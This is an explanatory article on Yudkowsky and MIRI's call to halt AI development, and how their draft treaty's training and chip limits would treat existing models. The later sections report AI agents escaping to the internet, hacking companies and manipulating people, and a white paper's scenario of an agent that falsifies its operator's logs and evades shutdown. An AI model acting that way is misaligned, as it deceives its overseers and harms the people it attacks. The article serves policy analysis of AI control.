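# Yudkowsky and MIRI's "shut it all down" position and what it means for existing AI systems

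## What Yudkowsky and MIRI asked for, from 2023 to 2025

"Shut it all down" is the slogan Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit he co-founded, use to call for a worldwide halt to the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone, and they think no one currently knows how to prevent that. Yudkowsky ended a magazine essay with the slogan in March 2023, and MIRI has since built a strategy, a book and a draft international agreement around the same demand. Companies have meanwhile put AI systems into everyday use, and it is not obvious whether "all" covers running those systems or only building stronger ones.

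Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who has worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means making a machine with humanlike breadth of ability pursue aims that people would endorse. Many regard him as a founder of the field, according to TIME's author page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment. MIRI recounts this history in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024), along with a December 2020 report by Nate Soares, who later wrote the book with Yudkowsky, that MIRI's main research push had "largely failed".

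### Making a model and running one

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. Developers start with random values and adjust them little by little so that the model's output better fits an enormous body of general data. They then do the same with a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. Developers don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can yet tell from them in any detail what the model will do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* (2025), compares this process to growing something rather than crafting it. Inference is running the finished model, when the computer uses the weights to produce an answer to a question without changing them.

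Training and running a model use the same specialised chips, called GPUs (graphics processing units). A common one, NVIDIA's H100, cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares put the largest datacentres of that year at hundreds of thousands of chips, and training one of the most powerful models took months on such chips. Running a model takes much less hardware, but a company that answers millions of users at once still needs many chips, and it can keep them in the same buildings it uses for training. "Shut it all down" is hard to interpret mainly because a ban on training would stop new models from being made without affecting finished ones, while a ban on large collections of chips would affect both.

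### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They say that training selects a model for its results, so the model ends up with whatever inner drives happened to produce those results, which may not be the drives its developers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having offspring, yet people now use birth control. Developers can correct such a mismatch in a weak system. But a superintelligence with the wrong drives, they argue, would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends, and humans could no more stop it than a ten-year-old could beat a top chess program. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one, so the first attempt would have to succeed. Since nobody knows how to ensure that, they conclude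 that building a superintelligence should be banned.

The conclusion is about machines that do not exist yet, built with present techniques and understanding. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with it, would add a "probably." It does not imply that today's chatbots threaten humanity, but two further beliefs make the distinction between present and future systems less clear. Yudkowsky thinks the critical thresholds may be impossible to see in advance, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing. In the book, he and Soares also say they do not know how capable an AI must be to start a chain in which each system builds a smarter one. It may have to be smarter than a human, they write, "or maybe a lot of dumber ones running for a long time would suffice." If the latter is true, running models matters as well as training them.

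### The TIME essay of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, he argued that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which is at least 30 years and far longer than the proposed pause.

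He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If the choice were his alone, he might have exempted AIs trained solely on biology and not on internet text, but he would have dropped even that exception if it complicated matters. He wanted all large GPU clusters shut down and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. He wanted governments to lower that ceiling over the years, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable systems on the same number of chips. He also wanted governments to track every GPU sold and be willing to bomb a datacentre that broke the ban.

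Yudkowsky says little about GPT-4 itself, and only in an aside on consciousness. He writes that fifty years earlier, most people aware of these issues would have agreed that once an AI speaks fluently, says it is self-aware and demands rights, people should stop casually owning and using it. The industry had already passed that line, and he thinks this was "probably correct", since the models of the day were most likely imitating such talk from their training data. But if GPT-5 were as big a leap as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he argues, nobody could justifiably keep saying "probably not self-aware", and being that unsure about one's own creation is reason enough to stop. So where he does consider whether people may keep using an existing model, he accepts that they may, but he objects to building its successor.

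This supports a narrow reading of the essay, in which Yudkowsky wants to halt new and stronger models but does not object to existing ones. The wording of the central demand also supports this reading, since the moratorium covers "new large training runs" and the ceiling applies to computing power used in training. In a note he added two days later to answer readers who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes, he describes the whole scheme as a global agreement "against large AI training runs". MIRI's January 2024 update summarises the essay in nearly the same terms and omits the closing of the clusters, although it presents the moratorium as the least that governments would have to do.

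The broad reading rests on one sentence, "Shut down all the large GPU clusters". Yudkowsky puts it next to a separate call to shut down all the large training runs, and it would be redundant if he only meant that the clusters must stop training. A cluster that is off cannot answer users' questions. Someone who favours the narrow reading can reply that he describes the clusters as the places "where the most powerful AIs are refined", and so identifies them by their role in training. That is a fair reply but not a strong one, because a company can train a model in a building one month and serve customers from it the next. The later note adds weak evidence for the broad reading, a remark about putting "first use of GPU farms" on the forbidden list. However, he is playing there on the phrase "first use of nuclear weapons", and he returns to training runs a few lines later.

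The essay gives no instructions about released models. Yudkowsky does not say how big a "large" cluster is, whether OpenAI should take GPT-4 offline or could keep offering it from smaller clusters, or what should happen to models whose weights the public could already download. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market.

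On balance, the narrow reading better describes what Yudkowsky wanted, since his reasons all concern machines smarter than any that existed and he never calls for withdrawing a model. But governments that carried out his list exactly would also have taken the largest AI services offline. Models small enough to run on a modest number of chips would have stayed available.

### MIRI's strategy of 2024

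MIRI made the demand its official programme in two documents. In the January update, its new chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The researchers had lost hope that alignment work would succeed in time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of them, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in nine years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public had taken arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought likely. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

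The policy goal in the January document is an international agreement to halt *progress* toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has changed drastically and governments can keep such systems out of reckless hands. In May, MIRI put its goal more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Under the heading "Shut it Down", it said its objective was now to persuade the most powerful governments to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" while there was still time. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

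The word "development" matters because, if the halt succeeded, the best models already in use would remain the frontier for as long as it lasted. A ban on developing frontier systems does not, at least on its face, cover those models, whereas a ban on frontier systems themselves would. Neither document contains a call to withdraw them. MIRI also made what it called a less dramatic request, for laboratories and governments to install an "off-switch" that would let them stop dangerous AI activity later if they decided to.

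MIRI did not want the halt to last forever. A footnote to the May strategy states that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that MIRI wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. A similar footnote in the January update adds that regulators might find it hard to tell when that moment had come. Soares suggested leaving AGI alone in the meantime and working on enhancing human intelligence or emulating whole human brains in computers, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise.

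### Chapter 13 of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On the web page for its thirteenth chapter, *Shut It Down*, they summarize their proposal as a decision by humanity to "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time". They argue that a national ban would not be enough because a superintelligence built in one country would kill people in all the others.

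The TIME essay called for closing the large clusters, while the book calls for monitoring them. In the chapter's first step, governments gather "all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs" into monitored places, and observers from several treaty powers check that nobody uses it for either purpose. The quoted sentence is the only one in the chapter's main proposal that mentions running AIs alongside training them. It applies only to *more powerful new* AIs, not to models already on the market when the treaty began, although a hasty reader could take it for a ban on inference. Mowshowitz also reads the proposal as monitoring datacentres to make sure that no one trains more capable systems.

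Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit for unmonitored chips very low, at eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Owning nine without international supervision would be illegal. For comparison, Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* puts a frontier training run at tens of thousands of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can calculate how many chips would be dangerous, and they do not claim that nine are. In their view, setting the limit too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. Few people would be affected because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, they note in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page of the supplement.

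The chapter also proposes making it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, since each advance lets a smaller and easier-to-hide set of chips do the same work. The supplement admits that even if all building stopped, people could study the inner workings of existing language models and find hints for better algorithms that would evade the monitors. Existing models therefore weaken the plan, though slowly, and it still does not call for their removal.

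They come close to saying that existing chatbots could stay. They write that the world needs to change, but that most people's daily lives would go on much as before while "some mad scientists" looked for other jobs, which suggests they don't expect every chatbot to disappear. In the closing chapter they tell ordinary readers, "We don't ask you to forgo using all AI tools." They acknowledge that people who refuse such tools may fall behind those who accept them, and they call this a real trap. This advice is for life before any treaty, so it doesn't settle what a treaty would permit, but in the supplement they also allow for monitored chips that go on running existing AIs such as ChatGPT.

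| Text | Development of new AI | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs; falling ceiling on training compute | No rule for released models; closing large clusters would stop services that run on them |
| MIRI, January 2024 | International agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI | No demand |
| MIRI, May 2024 | Worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development | No demand |
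| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | Global ban for a long period; no publication of research into stronger techniques | Readers need not give up all AI tools; more than eight top-end chips require monitoring |

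## The plan to stop development and keep existing models running

Yudkowsky and Soares address released models most plainly in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that a ban on advanced AI research need not take away modern chatbots or end the self-driving car industry. "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away", though it "wouldn't change quite so often", and people could keep working out how to fit it into their lives and the economy. They also favour exemptions for medical AI, as long as it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality".

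Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban could leave ChatGPT running, but they don't guarantee that it would. Their condition is that governments make sure nobody is using AI chips to develop more capable systems, so which services could continue would depend on how well inspectors could tell that use from others.

Another page of the supplement, *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, sounds harsher. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that ending AI research would involve shutting down "some enormous datacenters" and no longer making the most advanced AI chips, though most people wouldn't notice. The two pages are compatible if the closed datacenters are mainly used for training and enough others stay open to serve the public, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say this explicitly. AI chips last only a few years, so a company running an old chatbot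 would eventually have to replace its chips with less advanced ones.

Soares took the milder line in interviews. In an interview for *Will AI Kill Us All?* (September 2025), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked him whether a freeze would leave the United States ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares answered that stopping the race to superintelligence would not mean giving up ChatGPT, self-driving cars or narrow medical AI. He said other nations could still build their own self-driving cars, and the US could let them use its chips remotely. In December, he told the host of The Great Simplification podcast that monitors would probably verify that chips were doing "things like running current ais" and not developing more advanced ones (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025).

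### The limits on training

MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Under Article I of their draft, governments promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence. They also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

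Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but an inspector can't use that definition to judge a half-trained model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. Because nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, they instead limit the amount of computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Under Article II, governments also assume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so they don't have to prove intent.

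Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report it, hand over the code and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission.

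The Agreement sets a lower training limit for models that already exist. It bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model made before the Agreement took effect counts as post-training. Without that rule, a company could give its best finished model ten times as much further training before reaching the general ban.

The general ban's threshold is well below the computation used to train the leading models of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded it by the middle of that year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the Agreement, from May 2026, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and GPT-4 was the first. A developer starting from scratch under the Agreement would therefore be limited to less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

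Those older models would all remain legal to run. This is more lenient than the arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for setting a limit below current levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the superpowers to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues justify the leniency toward hosted services by saying that people have legitimate reasons to use them. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, they say only that it isn't feasible to stop people from using them, which doesn't imply that the models are harmless.

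### Chips and inspectors

Governments can't enforce a limit on computation unless they know where the chips are. Article V gives them 120 days to put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Large datacentres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above this threshold might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do.

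The number 16 is based partly on how long that many chips would need for a large training run. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues call these conditions realistic but optimistic, and conclude that people with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold but would find a banned training run somewhat impractical.

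The limit protects less well against illegal retraining of old models. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. A group could download an open-weight model and exceed that ceiling within three months on chips that no inspector visits, and governments would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work to detect it.

Inspectors would continuously check that the chips at declared sites do only permitted work. Scher and colleagues give "(extant versions of) ChatGPT" as an example of a service that could keep running on them. Inspectors could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work on other chips and compare the results.

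A physical difference between training and inference would give governments some help in stopping one while allowing the other. In a large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data and must keep sending one another their changes to the weights. Groups that answer users' questions have little to send. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk given while the draft was in progress, Aaron Scher explained how governments could use this difference by slowing the connections between groups. Large-scale training would become very inefficient, while chatbots would run much as before. Scher called this research early-stage and said that better methods of training on scattered chips could undermine the approach.

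If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Checking what an existing model is doing is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher also said that banning large training runs while allowing inference works for a world in which, to his knowledge, nobody has trained a dangerous model yet.

### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Under the Agreement, anyone in a member country could keep running it on monitored chips or on a small enough set of unmonitored ones. Training it again from scratch would be illegal because that would take three times the maximum computation allowed. Developers could train the existing model further, but each run could use only about 3% of the original training computation.

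| Size of one training run | What happens above it | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developer needs approval and monitoring | 0.3% | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 3% | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 33% | 2 years |

DeepSeek's upgrade of V3 shows how tight the 3% limit is. The company built DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on top of V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which implies that the upgrade took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten times the post-training ceiling. This second figure is crude because it is the difference between two rounded estimates, but it would have to be ten times too high for the upgrade to have fit under the ceiling in a single run.

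A company with a hosted chatbot could keep serving customers from a declared datacentre. It could rewrite the model's instructions, since prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the Agreement does not treat it as training. It could make small adjustments to the weights without approval, and somewhat larger ones with American and Chinese approval. The company would have to be in a member country, because Article I reserves supervised AI infrastructure for members. People elsewhere could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though according to the paper, governments could tighten the rules and cut non-members off from both chips and models.

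The Agreement would barely affect someone running an open-weight model at home. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit for training, but its owner could run it on a private machine without registering anything. Retraining it at home would also rarely trigger an inspection. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a typical PC would need one to three years of nonstop work to reach 10²² FLOP.

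People would lose next year's version of the chatbot. The company could lightly retrain its old model or build a new one with at most a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the Agreement's day-to-day work, could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. It could add other activities its director considers safe, but the examples don't include a general-purpose chatbot.

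Both bans apply to a single run, and neither Article II nor Article IV of the draft contains a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse to approve a chain of medium-sized runs. But a developer who kept each run just under 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and eleven such runs would together exceed the post-training ceiling. Negotiators would need to decide whether such a chain counts as one run.

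### Why research would stop too

The Agreement restricts research because, as the book also argues, better techniques let fewer chips do the same work. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from past studies that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would then take about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.2 × 10²² after four. The four-year figure is barely above the monitoring line, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much computation in nine days.

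Governments could respond by also cutting the permitted cluster size to a third each year. After four years, the limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one fifth of a single H100, which is within the range of an ordinary PC. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. So the restrictions on research would also let people keep running old models at home without inspections.

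Progress is also uneven. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Governments could have little warning of a similar breakthrough. Someone could also find an approach that needs far less computing power than current methods, and the limits on chips would not prevent its use.

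The threefold figure is in line with other estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that software for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, improves severalfold each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three to four times. But a month after the Agreement came out, Scher himself published a much higher estimate. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he looked at how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls, and one of his methods gave a sixtyfold drop per year. After weighing this against earlier work, he expected a drop of about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% chance of something between twofold and 200-fold. At twentyfold per year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²² FLOP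 in about 18 months. His range includes the threefold figure, so he does not refute it. But if his central estimate is close, even a short lapse in the research ban would do much more damage than the Agreement's numbers suggest.

Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, and into the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. They would monitor controlled research, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited" about restricting research and hope to keep the restrictions narrow.

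The draft would allow research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A hospital could therefore build a diagnostic tool around an existing model. But the authors' notes list better inference algorithms among the advances they want to stop. A laboratory that made an old model much more capable without changing its weights might be breaking the rules, even though ordinary prompting is allowed. The draft leaves the exact boundary to the officials in charge of research controls.

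### The other draft, on the book's website

Yudkowsky and Soares's website has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same training limits, including the 10²³ ceiling for older models, and the same 16-chip limit. According to a footnote, 16 chips is twice the eight that the book called clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. Scher also used eight in his August talk.

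The drafts differ mainly in who makes the decisions. Under the website's draft, all member states join a new International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-seat council settles most questions by majority vote. Under the Agreement, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. A company that wanted to update an old chatbot with a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report the run under the website's draft, and could go ahead if the agency neither objected nor asked for more time within 30 days. Under the Agreement, the company would have to wait for both governments' inspectors to sign off.

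Both papers say readers should treat their numbers "only as guesses". Under either draft, the head of the technical staff could immediately change the limits on training and on unmonitored chips if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

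## When existing models would have to be switched off too

Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running on two conditions. Inspectors must be able to tell what the chips are doing, and running the models must not be dangerous in itself. Any datacentre that fails the first condition has to shut down. If the models fail the second, governments need a different set of rules, because Scher and colleagues wrote their draft on the assumption that the models of August 2025 met it.

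### Chips that inspectors cannot check

The first condition, in the third paragraph of Article VII, applies when the Coalition Technical Body decides that its methods don't give enough assurance that a set of chips isn't doing prohibited work. The operator must then power the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. Nobody has to show that the operator broke a rule. Even a company running only an old translation model would have to stop if inspectors couldn't confirm that it was running nothing else.

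How often this would happen depends partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues think today's chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner get around remote monitoring. Until better tools are ready, they say, a datacentre would probably have to be monitored continuously on site or shut off. They rely on an outside estimate that secure mechanisms inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another year or two. For the first few years, a chatbot could therefore go offline simply because too few trusted inspectors were available to monitor its datacentre.

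Some operators could avoid a shutdown by accepting hardware limits. The technical body could slow the connections between chips, cap how fast the chips calculate, or restrict their numerical precision. Militaries and intelligence agencies, which may not want foreign inspectors near their computers, could get more automated and less intrusive checks. Those checks would still have to be convincing, because the power-off rule has no exemption for sensitive sites. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so the rule would probably constrain other countries more than those two.

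Similarly, chip factories must stop production wherever governments cannot track it, until they can. Since datacentres have to keep replacing their chips, a long stoppage would gradually take existing services offline even if every site passed its inspections.

### Models that are dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues state the second condition in their answer to people who would rather pause later. They write that if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference or do a large part of AI development itself, governments must control inference as well as training. Their draft focuses on preventing training, and they warn that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

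A model that can do AI research is a problem for the plan even if it never harms anyone directly, because people could use it to get around the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues think governments can enforce those restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people, gather intelligence on them and protect whistleblowers among them. A capable model would allow more research without adding people for governments to monitor. Somebody could run it for months to find a way to train AI with less computation, then use that method on a cluster too small to require inspection.

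Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute longer before it answers, as OpenAI did with its o-series. Scher and colleagues mention this as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs. They still expect the agreement to be enough if governments adopt it soon.

Low-bandwidth cabling hampers large-scale training but would not solve this problem. A model designing a new training algorithm can send its answers through the same slow cable as a model planning a holiday, and inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart by their power use or network traffic. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, but they would still need to read the text and understand its purpose, which a user could hide by splitting a research project into coding questions that each look routine.

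Many AI companies already monitor their customers' requests, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether this monitoring is comprehensive, or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. Inspectors would also have to work without seeing more private user data or military secrets than verification requires. Scher and colleagues warn that the checks will become harder the longer governments wait, and might eventually become impossible.

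If that happened, the power-off rule could apply to inference too. Article VII requires operators to switch off chips when inspectors cannot rule out "prohibited activities". It gives large-scale training as an example but does not limit the phrase to training, and Article VIII prohibits some kinds of AI research. On a strict reading, a datacentre might have to close because nobody could verify that its chatbot wasn't doing that research. Negotiators could confine the rule to training, but then they would need another way to stop models from doing research that humans are banned from doing.

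### Whether the models of 2026 can advance AI research

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is strong evidence that the situation has changed. METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading companies building them. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and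 October 2025.

The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

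Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the 80% applies to the whole increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be moving at only about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. This calculation is rough, and METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check the figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

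The finding also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The August 2025 premise requires that running existing models doesn't *substantially* advance the work. A near-doubling of the pace, mostly due to AI, would be substantial, so the premise probably no longer holds for the strongest models of late 2026, although the evidence comes from one company. It still looks reasonable for older models such as DeepSeek-V3.

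There are two reasons not to go further than that. First, METR measured what models contribute inside a company with code written by thousands of colleagues, huge clusters and regular training runs, and a halt would take much of this away. Second, in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

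The trend matters as well as the current level. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. That date would be earlier than the range Scher and colleagues cited.

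The draft exempts models from the general training ban according to when developers made them and contains no test of how much they can contribute to research, so governments that adopted it now would have to decide which existing models are safe to run. They could keep 2025 models in ordinary service and withdraw the strongest 2026 models, or they could confine the newer models to sites where inspectors monitor the requests. Either would be a large change to a plan that was meant to leave existing services alone.

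### What Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares marked the first anniversary of their book in September 2026 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post written with Duncan Sabien. They recount that AI agents at OpenAI escaped and reached the internet, and that some then hacked other companies. They also describe a similar case at Anthropic, in which an agent manipulated people. By March, they write, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its Mythos model.

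These cases weaken the assumption that only training is dangerous. A limit on new training runs would not stop people from using finished models to break into computers, or finished agents from doing so on their own. But the incidents fell far short of the human extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and a government could respond to them with better containment instead of a general withdrawal of existing models.

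MIRI and Soares continued to describe their goal as stopping development. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), said the institute had been working since 2024 to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt was needed, and it highlighted MIRI's article in The Hill calling for a halt on frontier AI development. In September, Soares warned in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone *builds* smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die. In October he called for limits on advanced AI development, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). None of these statements mentions withdrawing released models.

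### The off-switch

MIRI's request for an off-switch, first made in 2024, could affect released models more directly. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained the idea to a Canadian parliamentary committee after the institute published its draft agreement. He meant that governments should acquire the technical, institutional and legal means to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" if they ever found the political will. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that "branding is hard" and that building an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development.

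Bourgon said these restrictions would cover the development, deployment and diffusion of very powerful general systems on the way to superintelligence. Deployment includes running a model for users, and diffusion includes spreading it to others. An off-switch of this kind could therefore be used on an existing model, but building one would not commit anyone to using it, so Parliament could support it and still let every current chatbot run.

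US federal and state authorities currently have no quick, lawful way to cut power to an AI system they believe has escaped its operator's control, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

In the paper, a power cut is the last of six steps. Before that, people could detect the problem, disconnect the system or revoke its passwords, shut down the model, close the datacentre, or force network companies to cut it off. Each step can fail. For example, an agent may hold credentials nobody knows about, or copies may already be running on computers the developer doesn't control. Even a power cut may not work, because datacentres have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

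Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented space in a shared datacentre, so the original developer has no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent hacks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

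A rogue system could run on clusters that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those needed to train it. MIRI's draft would help with the larger ones. Governments would have inspectors on site and a register of clusters above the monitoring limit, and might eventually be able to disable chips remotely, even at sites with backup power. But Colgan and colleagues also warn that shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The register would not list the small clusters where it might go.

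An Anthropic co-founder told the BBC in September that governments may need to make kill switches mandatory, according to AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026). The Brown paper suggests that such a law would need to settle the practical steps of a shutdown in advance. It criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

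An off-switch of this kind would not work well on an open-weight model. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it from all users at once by turning those computers off. Published weights are a file, and each person who downloads it has a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. Deleting the original does not affect the copies.

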